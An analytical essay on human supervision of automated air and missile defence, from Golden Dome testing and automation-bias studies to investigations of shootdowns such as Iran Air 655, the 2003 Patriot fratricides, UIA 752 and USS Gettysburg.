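The Pentagon ran its first two large tests of Golden Dome's software and sensor-to-weapon links in 2026, one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, told a conference in August that the tests covered the largest ranges the military had ever used for such tests. DefenseScoop reports that companies could watch whether or not they had a contract on the programme.

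Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already announced a "first milestone test" in June, probably the one at White Sands. The Debrief (2026) quotes him as saying that Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat, a system that used a directed-energy weapon, "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats". He said that it defeated every one of the threats, which were drones and cruise missiles.

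If so, the test shows that software can run an engagement from detection to destruction under range conditions. But the Pentagon released few technical details, and the public accounts don't give the number of threats. If there were ten, a perfect score would still be consistent with a long-run miss rate of about one in four. The accounts also mention no friendly or civilian tracks, so they provide no evidence on false engagements.

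General Guetlein wants Golden Dome's automation slider to run "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Each setting needs some evidence of its own. Silent running can show what the software would do at any setting, but not how well a crew would supervise it. Testers would also have to try changing the setting during a raid.

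Evidence on friendly traffic should be fairly easy to collect for the layers that defend against aircraft and cruise missiles. Tens of thousands of flights cross US airspace every day, so software running silently could process 30,000 friendly tracks in about a day, though few of them would be hard cases.

The interceptors in orbit are much harder to test because the harmless objects that most resemble their targets are space rockets. If the world launches about 300 a year, a year of silent running without a mistake would support an upper limit of only 1 in 100 on the rate of mistakes, which still allows three false engagements a year. Testers would have to rely heavily on simulation and on written restrictions, such as a ban on automatic fire at a single rocket from a known spaceport.

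The companies building these interceptors must pass four "gates": completing a design and testing its parts, building something that can go into space, proving that it works there, and proving that it works within the wider system. Guetlein will then ask whether it is affordable and can be produced in large numbers. He describes no test of whether the system holds fire when it should, though the fourth gate would be a natural place to add one. Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the contracts awarded so far include no rule connecting sensors to weapons, and no test to prove such a rule.

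Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year and said he wanted to find out where the system fails, although its funding for 2027 was then uncertain. It is also unclear how much independent scrutiny those tests will get. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had planned to oversee Golden Dome's testing before the department cut most of the office's staff. According to Defense Daily, when Senator Mark Kelly asked Hegseth whether those plans were the reason for the cuts, Hegseth said the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome". With fewer independent testers, the programme office will probably do more of the checking itself, and it has to deliver the shield by the summer of 2028.

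## Keeping human supervision effective

Tests can show how often the software makes mistakes. A force that relies on a person to catch those mistakes also has to know how often the person catches them, and providing an "approve" or "veto" button doesn't show that. An officer who approves a shot has made a real decision only if they would have refused given different evidence on the screen.

### How supervisors fail

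*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. An air defence officer might fire at an airliner because the software recommends it, or overlook a missile because the software gives no alert. Some officers make these mistakes because they never look at the evidence, while others notice something wrong but defer to the software anyway. More time or a better display could help officers who never looked, but those who defer need to know when the software tends to be wrong.

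Complacency builds more slowly, as supervisors who have seen nothing go wrong stop checking. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an article for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, attributes it to long stable periods with few critical decisions, monotony, fatigue and boredom. Patriot crews on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). In the earlier example of a battery in automatic mode, a harmless track that would trigger a shot appeared about once every 1,000 hours. An operator on 12-hour shifts would therefore work about 83 shifts between necessary vetoes.

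Supervisors also lose skill, because when software handles the routine tracks, they get less of the practice that teaches people to read a radar picture but must still deal with the harder, unusual tracks. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory was already studying the shift from operating air defence systems to supervising them in the 2000s. Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they had taught themselves much of what they knew about Patriot, particularly on deployment, when they had time with the equipment. If software takes over the tasks they learned from, the next crew may know less.

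The opposite of automation bias is unwarranted mistrust, or "algorithm aversion", in which people reject advice from software that is more reliable than their own judgement. Crews can learn this mistrust from false alarms. An officer who doubted every "hostile" label would often have been right on the quiet day in the earlier example, but in a raid the same doubt would let attackers through. Telling crews to be more sceptical is a poor general remedy because it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

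### Approving shots and vetoing them

Under management by consent, the officer's work rises with the number of shots, and in a quiet hour there is almost none. Management by exception doesn't force the officer to look, but to stop a shot the officer has to be watching, notice that it is coming, understand why, and object before the deadline. Management by exception saves a lot of work during a raid, but it depends on constant attention during the long quiet periods, when people are worst at staying attentive.

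Cowen and Williams prefer management by consent, except when there is almost no time left, because it keeps the operator active. They would also make operators criticise the software's plan and ask what would happen if circumstances changed. Their article contains no test data. Nobody can ask "what if" questions in a 28-second window, so the advice suits a staff preparing for an attack expected in a few hours.

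Some experimental evidence supports leaving people an active part. In Hancock (2014), *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, twelve professional pilots did tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks in a flight simulator. Targeting meant identifying a target, selecting a weapon and releasing it, and automation did none, some or all of this. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept weapon release for themselves than when automation did all the targeting, even though full automation left them with less to do. The study was small and measured attention to a separate task, so it does not show that the pilots would have caught a targeting error.

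Researchers have also compared the two kinds of management in a simulation where people supervised several strike drones. Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets. An air defence commander should expect the same trade-off, although the simulated task, attacking a fixed list of ground targets, differs from defending a ship.

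The effectiveness of human supervision depends heavily on the length of the veto window. An officer who needs ten seconds to notice an alert, read the evidence and object cannot make a considered veto in the six seconds that some close-in systems take to engage. The officer can only act on habit or a prior plan, such as allowing every shot or stopping any that looks odd. A prior plan can still be useful if, for example, a friendly helicopter is due back from the north and the officer is ready to stop any shot in that direction. But the officer made that decision before the track appeared, so the crew could have built it into the system's limits instead.

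A longer window does not help much if many tracks share it. Suppose twelve tracks appear at once, eleven of them missiles and one an airliner that the software has mislabelled. The officer has 30 seconds and needs 10 seconds to review each track, so there is time to review only three. The officer always recognises the airliner if they review it.

| Arrangement | Chance of firing at the airliner | Missiles nobody fires at, on average |
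|---|---|---|
| Consent, tracks in random order | None | About 8 of 11 |
| Exception, tracks in random order | 75% | None |
| Exception, most doubtful tracks first | None, if the airliner is among the three most doubtful | None |
| Consent for aircraft-like tracks, exception for the rest | None, if the software can tell that the airliner resembles an aircraft | None, if no more than three tracks need approval |

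If the officer sees tracks in random order, management by consent, where the officer must approve each engagement, lets most of the missiles through. Management by exception, where the software fires unless the officer vetoes it, will probably shoot down the airliner. Choosing which tracks the officer sees improves on both. A planner should therefore put at least as much effort into the order of the queue as into the choice between approving and vetoing. Neither of the better arrangements works if the software is confidently wrong, for example, 99% sure that the airliner is a ballistic missile, because the officer would never see the track that most needed checking.

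### What studies of crews and cadets found

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about what was happening rather than what to do. The crews made these mostly by matching what they saw to patterns they knew, and sometimes by building a story that would explain it. When they chose an action, they nearly always recognised a suitable one from experience, and they compared several options in only 5% of those decisions.

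A fast approval is therefore not necessarily thoughtless. An officer who has followed a track for five minutes may recognise an attack at once. But recognition depends on seeing features such as speed, height and route. If the display replaces them with the word "hostile", the officer sees only the software's conclusion. The findings also suggest that a ranked list of ten plans would help with a comparison that experienced crews rarely make. The study concerns real operations, which is a strength, but it relies on memory and does not measure how often the crews were right.

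Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9, and automation bias had the second lowest, 3.0. Most of the soldiers said their training had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the machine when deciding whether to fire.

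That is only partly reassuring, because people are poor judges of their own biases. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried about automation bias more than the others did, though the groups were too small for a proper comparison. The interviews also suggest that the top-ranked problem causes much of the bias, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault affects the radar has no reason to question a track. Obedience to training can have the same result. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Army researchers concluded that the crews "did what they had been trained to do", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

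Measuring how people respond to bad advice takes an experiment, because interviews record what crews believe. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times, and then classified ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, the person received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could then change the answer.

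People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The modelled chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising the task, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing between two choices. Many of them had little judgement of their own to rely on instead of the AI's, so their results are weak evidence of how trained operators would behave.

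Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
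| The same, modelled for rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last row probably isn't strong evidence of mistrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues say they used only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals suggest otherwise. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds, and about four in nine of those, or about 524, came with AI advice. The comparison contains 516 rounds, nearly all of them. Since the study counted advice as followed only if the person changed an answer, a cadet who had already given the right answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

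The result on automation bias is sounder. The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while this made little difference to the public (11.7% against 11.4%). Commanders should want crews whose trust depends on evidence of testing. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the two surveys were three years apart.

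The rate of bias could easily be higher in combat. The experiment's time limits were realistic, but each cadet had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, whereas an operator often sees the software's label first. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator whose software has been right for months has far more reason to stop checking than a cadet in a 12-minute survey. The test also did not measure the failure most likely on a long watch, which is missing a threat because the software gave no alert.

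### Whether setting limits counts as control

Bode and Watts think the operator's job itself has become the problem. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up in "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators do little except allow or stop a shot, but to decide, they have only seconds to judge a chain of reasoning in which no person took part. Bode and Watts also fear that militaries have come to accept this arrangement as normal without debating it, and that it will lower the standard of human control in any treaty on autonomous weapons.

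They base this partly on a close study of failures in which four air defence systems brought down civilian or friendly military aircraft. Such failures show how the role can lead trained people to fail, but not how often, because investigators seldom examine cases in which an operator stops a bad shot.

Defenders of current practice reply that people control these systems by setting the zone, the types of target and the hours of operation in advance. Bode and Watts accept that such limits exist, but think the interaction between human and machine at the moment of use is decisive.

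The earlier figures give the defenders some support. In that example, using automatic mode for only half an hour a day cut the chance of firing at a harmless track over a month from 51% to 1.5%, even with no veto. Without the time limit, an operator who stopped half of such shots would have cut it only to about 30%.

But if the limits provide the control, a force should not also count the operator as a safeguard. It should calculate the risk assuming the operator will not intervene, and tighten the limits if that risk is unacceptable. The commander who sets the limits then becomes the real supervisor, and needs to understand the software and the airspace at least as well as the operator would.

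Limits can also become unsuitable after they are set, for example if an airline diverts flights into the zone or a friendly squadron returns early. The operator can watch whether the assumptions behind the automatic mode still hold and switch it off when they don't. This is more manageable than vetoing shots at the last second because the operator can do it over minutes, even if an engagement lasts only six seconds.

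### What a supervisor needs

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control and want them written into international law. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. The operator must also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but warn that it cannot fix everything. This seems right, since training cannot give the operator more time to veto an attack.

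Training can give operators a better understanding of the system. Drzymala and colleagues found that the Army taught and assessed Patriot operation mainly as a set of procedures. They recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and what its limits are. An operator who knows only which setting to change may not realise that the change has made the radar less likely to detect something else.

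The display has to show when the software is in difficulty. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat that holds its position by running its engine harder while seaweed fouls the propeller. Everything looks normal until the engine reaches its limit, and then the system fails suddenly. They want automation to warn people while it is still compensating. In air defence, fusion software might keep a track smooth after one of its two radars fails. The officer should be able to see that the track depends on a single radar before having to approve a shot at the target.

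Supervisors also need practice at staying alert, but Drzymala and colleagues point out that crews seldom watch a screen for hours until they are deployed, when mistakes are most dangerous. Cowen and Williams suggest simulating critical events to keep people alert. Commanders could insert false recommendations into a long training watch, provided that the launchers are disconnected. This would also measure how well the crew supervises. If an officer catches all ten of ten planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as in the software tests. Catching thirty out of thirty would lower this limit to about 10%.

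### Signs that supervision is only nominal

A very high approval rate is the easiest sign to find and the easiest to misread, because a good officer will approve nearly everything if the software is nearly always right. Commanders should compare that rate with the error rate found in testing. If tests show that 3% of recommendations are bad and a crew has refused only 2 out of 1,000, the crew has probably approved at least 28 bad ones.

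Approval times are more informative. The system can record how long each piece of evidence is on screen before the officer approves. If the evidence takes six seconds to read and the officer usually approves in two, the officer may not be reading it. Experienced crews recognise familiar attacks quickly, so the better test is whether the officer slows down for doubtful tracks. An officer who spends the same two seconds on a ballistic missile and an aircraft with no transponder is probably not assessing either of them.

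Another sign, according to Drzymala and colleagues, is that operators turn off or ignore alerts. They may have good reason if most alerts are false, but they can then lose track of which mode the system is in. Commanders should find out why the crew stopped paying attention to the alerts before ordering them to turn the alerts back on.

Commanders should also check whether crews practise refusing the system's recommendations. Exercises usually reward a crew for destroying the incoming missile, so refusing a recommendation can feel like failure. Some exercises should include recommendations that the crew ought to reject, and the crew should rehearse stopping the shot, aborting an interceptor already in flight and telling headquarters why. Drzymala and colleagues want the Army to grade supervision skills separately from the outcome of the battle. An officer who held fire for a sound reason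 could then get credit for it, even if the track later turned out to be hostile.

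## What investigated shootdowns show

Investigators have reconstructed several shootdowns in which people could have held fire but didn't. Some crews misread correct information from the computer, and others believed its errors.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but people made the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers gave the order and an operator pressed a "firing authorize" button, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's one working close-in gun was in automatic mode but set to "hold fire". The public version of the report omits the section on the ship's other automatic settings.

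Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, recording a steady climb and a civilian transponder code. But the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read it from a smaller display.

The mistake about the aircraft's identity began when the identification supervisor selected the airliner on a transponder reader as it took off, then left the reader's range setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The reader did not follow the airliner towards the ship and kept picking up signals from near Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian military. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, sending a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

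After that, most of the team believed a fighter was approaching. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing past 12,000 feet. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the report without checking the altitude on his own console. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit.

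Rogers had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For much of that time he was fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his guns jammed. His adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but Rogers waited until it was 10 nautical miles away. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship.

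The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Senior reviewers disagreed about how much the crew's false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought they might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had been decisive, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. He put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. These officers were judging their own side, but the investigators did acknowledge that the ship's data tapes contradicted the crew's reports.

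They recommended showing altitude on the large screens and flying some exercise drones like airliners. They also wanted a transponder reader that would automatically follow the selected track. This added automation would probably have prevented the false F-14 report.

### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait used this permission to fire at a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members.

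The public findings do not specify the firing mode. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says the crew chose to launch. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol during the war "largely automatic". Both descriptions could be true if the crew formally made the decision but had learned to follow the computer's label.

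The radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The software gave that label to objects with a matching flight profile and no transponder reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

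Coalition aircraft could identify themselves with an encrypted reply or a simpler unencrypted code. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had responded to any signal during the mission. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the unencrypted codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the transponder had no power.

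The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. Patriot training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to relabel the aircraft, but a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has a strong reason not to wait.

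US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair to the crew, since others had made important mistakes earlier, such as planning return routes without allowing for where the batteries were.

### The F-18 near Karbala

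On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The two accounts of how it happened differ greatly on the role the Patriot system's automation played.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the batteries and the command centre more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

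In Hawley's version, an order to ready the launchers triggered an automatic launch that nobody intended. He attributes the false missile track to radar interference. The two versions might be consistent if Central Command treated the order to ready the launchers as an order to launch. Its public summary did not explain how the operators made their mistake. Hawley led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, so his account of the mode deserves considerable weight, although he published it 14 years after the event.

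The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose interference gives each battery a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false missile. If the errors are independent, both batteries will show one 1 time in 10,000. If the same interference affects both in the same way, both will show one 1 time in 100, and the second report adds no evidence. A command centre therefore needs to know whether two reports could share a cause of error before it treats one as confirming the other.

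Neither account gives the exact time the crews had. An Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he did not abort the interceptor in flight, but Central Command said nobody would face discipline. Hawley thinks the board's recommendation reflected hindsight bias, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

### Rare mistakes and misplaced trust

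The Defense Science Board blamed the Patriot incidents on three broad weaknesses. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, Aegis and AWACS did not share a reliable air picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were only nine missile engagements, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

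Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500. But Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among its 11 engagements, which is 18%. Crews could therefore see the system work correctly day after day and still have good reason to doubt it whenever it recommended firing. A peacetime exercise with 500 friendly flights would probably not have revealed the problem.

Soldiers reported close calls in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot. It then cut operators' training, staffed crews with less experienced people and expected them to trust the system without question. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automation. He says a senior warrant officer on the later investigation told him it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley is describing his own success, but the British inquiry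 and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

Hawley criticises the content of the training as well as its length. The Army certified crews on routine drills, which prepared them for cases the software could already handle. When something unusual appeared, the crew had no better way to deal with it than the computer did. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. A battery whose manual puts it at level 5 on the ten-level scale could operate much closer to level 10.

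The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, along with better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators how to question the system's labels. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and soldiers still left air battle jobs before becoming really proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot.

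The British inquiry's reviewer recommended simpler changes that would take none of a crew's time during an engagement. Every aircraft would need a successful identification check from a control authority after take-off, and Tornado cockpits would display a warning for every kind of transponder failure.

Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks. He warns that operators who distrust the system too much can hold it back until it is overwhelmed.

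### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Bode and Watts include the case in their study of failures in air defence.

By Iran's account, an operator of a short-range Tor missile launcher chose to fire without the permission he needed. The crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar properly, so the display showed the airliner's direction wrong by more than 100 degrees. A Revolutionary Guards commander said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach headquarters and had ten seconds to decide.

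The ten seconds cannot fully explain the shootdown, because the operator fired a second missile about half a minute after the first. Iranian investigators blamed the misaligned radar and the operator's mistakes. A Canadian forensic team agreed that he had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, but said that Iran had left much unexplained. It also criticised Iran for keeping its airspace open to airliners. The authorities had hours to close it, and doing so would have protected the airliner however badly the launcher crew performed.

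### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024. The aircraft were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after the carrier group's first strikes on the Houthis. One destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected. The other missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

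Published accounts of the Navy's investigation describe people who had lost track of the battle, and do not say that software chose or fired on the targets by itself. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

The ship's equipment also gave the crew poor information. Militarnyi reports faults in its identification systems, including the friend-or-foe system. The crew mistook the returning jets for incoming missiles, although others in the group could see that the jets were friendly, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

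Both shots came within about a minute, but the conditions for the mistake had been developing for much longer. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the ship had been back with the carrier group for only three days and the group had lacked integrated training. The Houthis had also responded to the strikes with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected.

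The Navy's investigators judged the shootdown preventable. Task & Purpose reports that they also thought physical and psychological factors might have made it harder for the watch team to understand what was happening. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

### The F-15s over Kuwait

In a more recent case, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, a term that could cover missile batteries or fighters, so a ground-based system may not have been involved.

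People familiar with the incident later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F-18 of shooting down the US F-15s (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single jet may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Janes reports that Iranian pilots claimed their own raid had confused the Kuwaitis, but the pilots had an obvious interest in saying so.

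None of these accounts contains a finding about automation. If the reports about the fighter are right, the pilot of a crewed aircraft probably made the mistake. The case should not count as evidence against automatic air defence unless an investigation shows that software contributed.

### Would more automation have helped?

The table leaves out the Kuwaiti case, which has no published finding on its cause.

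| Case | Wrong machine classification | People misread correct data | Identification equipment failed | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | No, Aegis did not identify aircraft types | Yes, they reported a descent during a climb | No, but the reader did not follow its target | Yes, internal voice circuits were overloaded |
| Tornado | Yes, as an anti-radiation missile | Not reported | Yes, the Tornado's transponder | Yes, the battery lacked the wider picture |
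| F-18, 2003 | Yes, as a ballistic missile | No, the track itself was wrong | General weakness, role here unclear | Yes, units reinforced one another's error |
| Ukraine International 752 | Not reported | No, the displayed direction was wrong | Not reported, but the radar was misaligned | Yes, no contact with headquarters |
| Gettysburg | Not reported | Partly, friendly tracks were available | Yes, aboard the ship | Yes, others knew the jets were friendly |

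Poor coordination appears in every row, but the category is so broad that investigators can find some of it in almost any accident. The other columns are more useful for deciding what to automate.

On the Vincennes, a more automated display would probably have helped. The computer's data were accurate, but whether automatic fire would also have helped depends on which data the firing rule used. The airliner was flying at about 197 metres per second, so a minimum speed of 270 metres per second, like the one considered earlier, would have excluded it. Under a rule to fire at anything inbound that did not answer radio warnings, the system would have shot it down.

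A human made the decision to fire on the Tornado, but this did not prevent the shootdown because the crew had little to go on except the computer's label. Removing the automatic label would have given the crew more to judge but also more work, with up to 50 tracks to follow. Tighter criteria for the label look like a better remedy, because they could have been set before the war and would not have slowed the crew down.

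The 2003 F-18 shootdown is the strongest case for less automation. If Hawley is right, the separate firing decision suggested earlier would probably have prevented the shot. The command centre would have approved the shot anyway if Central Command's summary is right, but a person would still have had another chance to notice that something was wrong.

Automatic fire would not have made the misaligned launcher in Tehran safer, because the computer would have used the same false direction. Software could have compared the launcher's tracks with civilian radar and warned that a known airliner was missing from its expected place. The Gettysburg's crew needed a similar aid. Letting the ship's faulty system fire by itself would have been worse, but automatic sharing of friendly tracks might have helped if the crew could also see when their own identification equipment had failed.

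### The defences that worked

These cases cannot show how often automation fails, because they are all failures. In one successful defence, in January 2024, the close-in gun on USS Gravely stopped a Houthi cruise missile that was already too close for a person to start reviewing it. Officials did not say publicly whether the gun fired automatically or a sailor had approved the engagement while the missile was further out. The intercept shows the value of a fast last defence, but it is not evidence of how the gun would respond to a friendly helicopter.

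Patriot's record in 2003 is more informative because it includes both successes and mistakes. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or deaths. The Board called this a substantial success, although the missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as those fired in 1991 had. Even nine successes in nine engagements would be consistent with a long-run failure rate of up to about 28%.

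Failing to fire can also kill. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired at the missiles, though an automatic close-in gun might have stopped one or both. The US Navy then made clear to captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first, and the investigators of the Iran Air 655 shootdown listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers. Studying either case alone would make one kind of error look much more important than the other.

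### Why the public hears more about accidents

Investigators publish far more about shootdowns of friendly or civilian aircraft than about successful intercepts. After such a shootdown, bereaved families and often a foreign government want answers. Without that pressure, a military would prefer not to explain how its weapons work.

Simply counting accidents makes automation look worse than it is. Accident reports might look much the same whether two false engagements came from 11 shots or 1,100. Patriot in 2003 is unusual because the total number of shots is public.

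But secrecy also hides mistakes. According to Task & Purpose, Central Command's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the aircraft the ship had shot down. The Navy made the near miss public about a year later, and might never have done so if both missiles had missed. The public may never learn of a shot at a false track that hits nothing. Bad shots that an alert operator stops will also go unreported, so the record also understates how often human supervision works.

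Official accounts of success also need checking. The US Army celebrated Patriot's success against Scuds in 1991, but independent scientists soon disputed that success. Outsiders may struggle even to establish who was operating a weapon. In Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, analysts had to compare walls, roads and buildings at different sites to argue that a battery was American.

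To correct these biases, forces would have to count all their engagements, including the ones a person stopped, and record which mode the system was in each time. Publishing more accident reports would not correct the biases. Forces could publish the totals and still keep the technical details secret.
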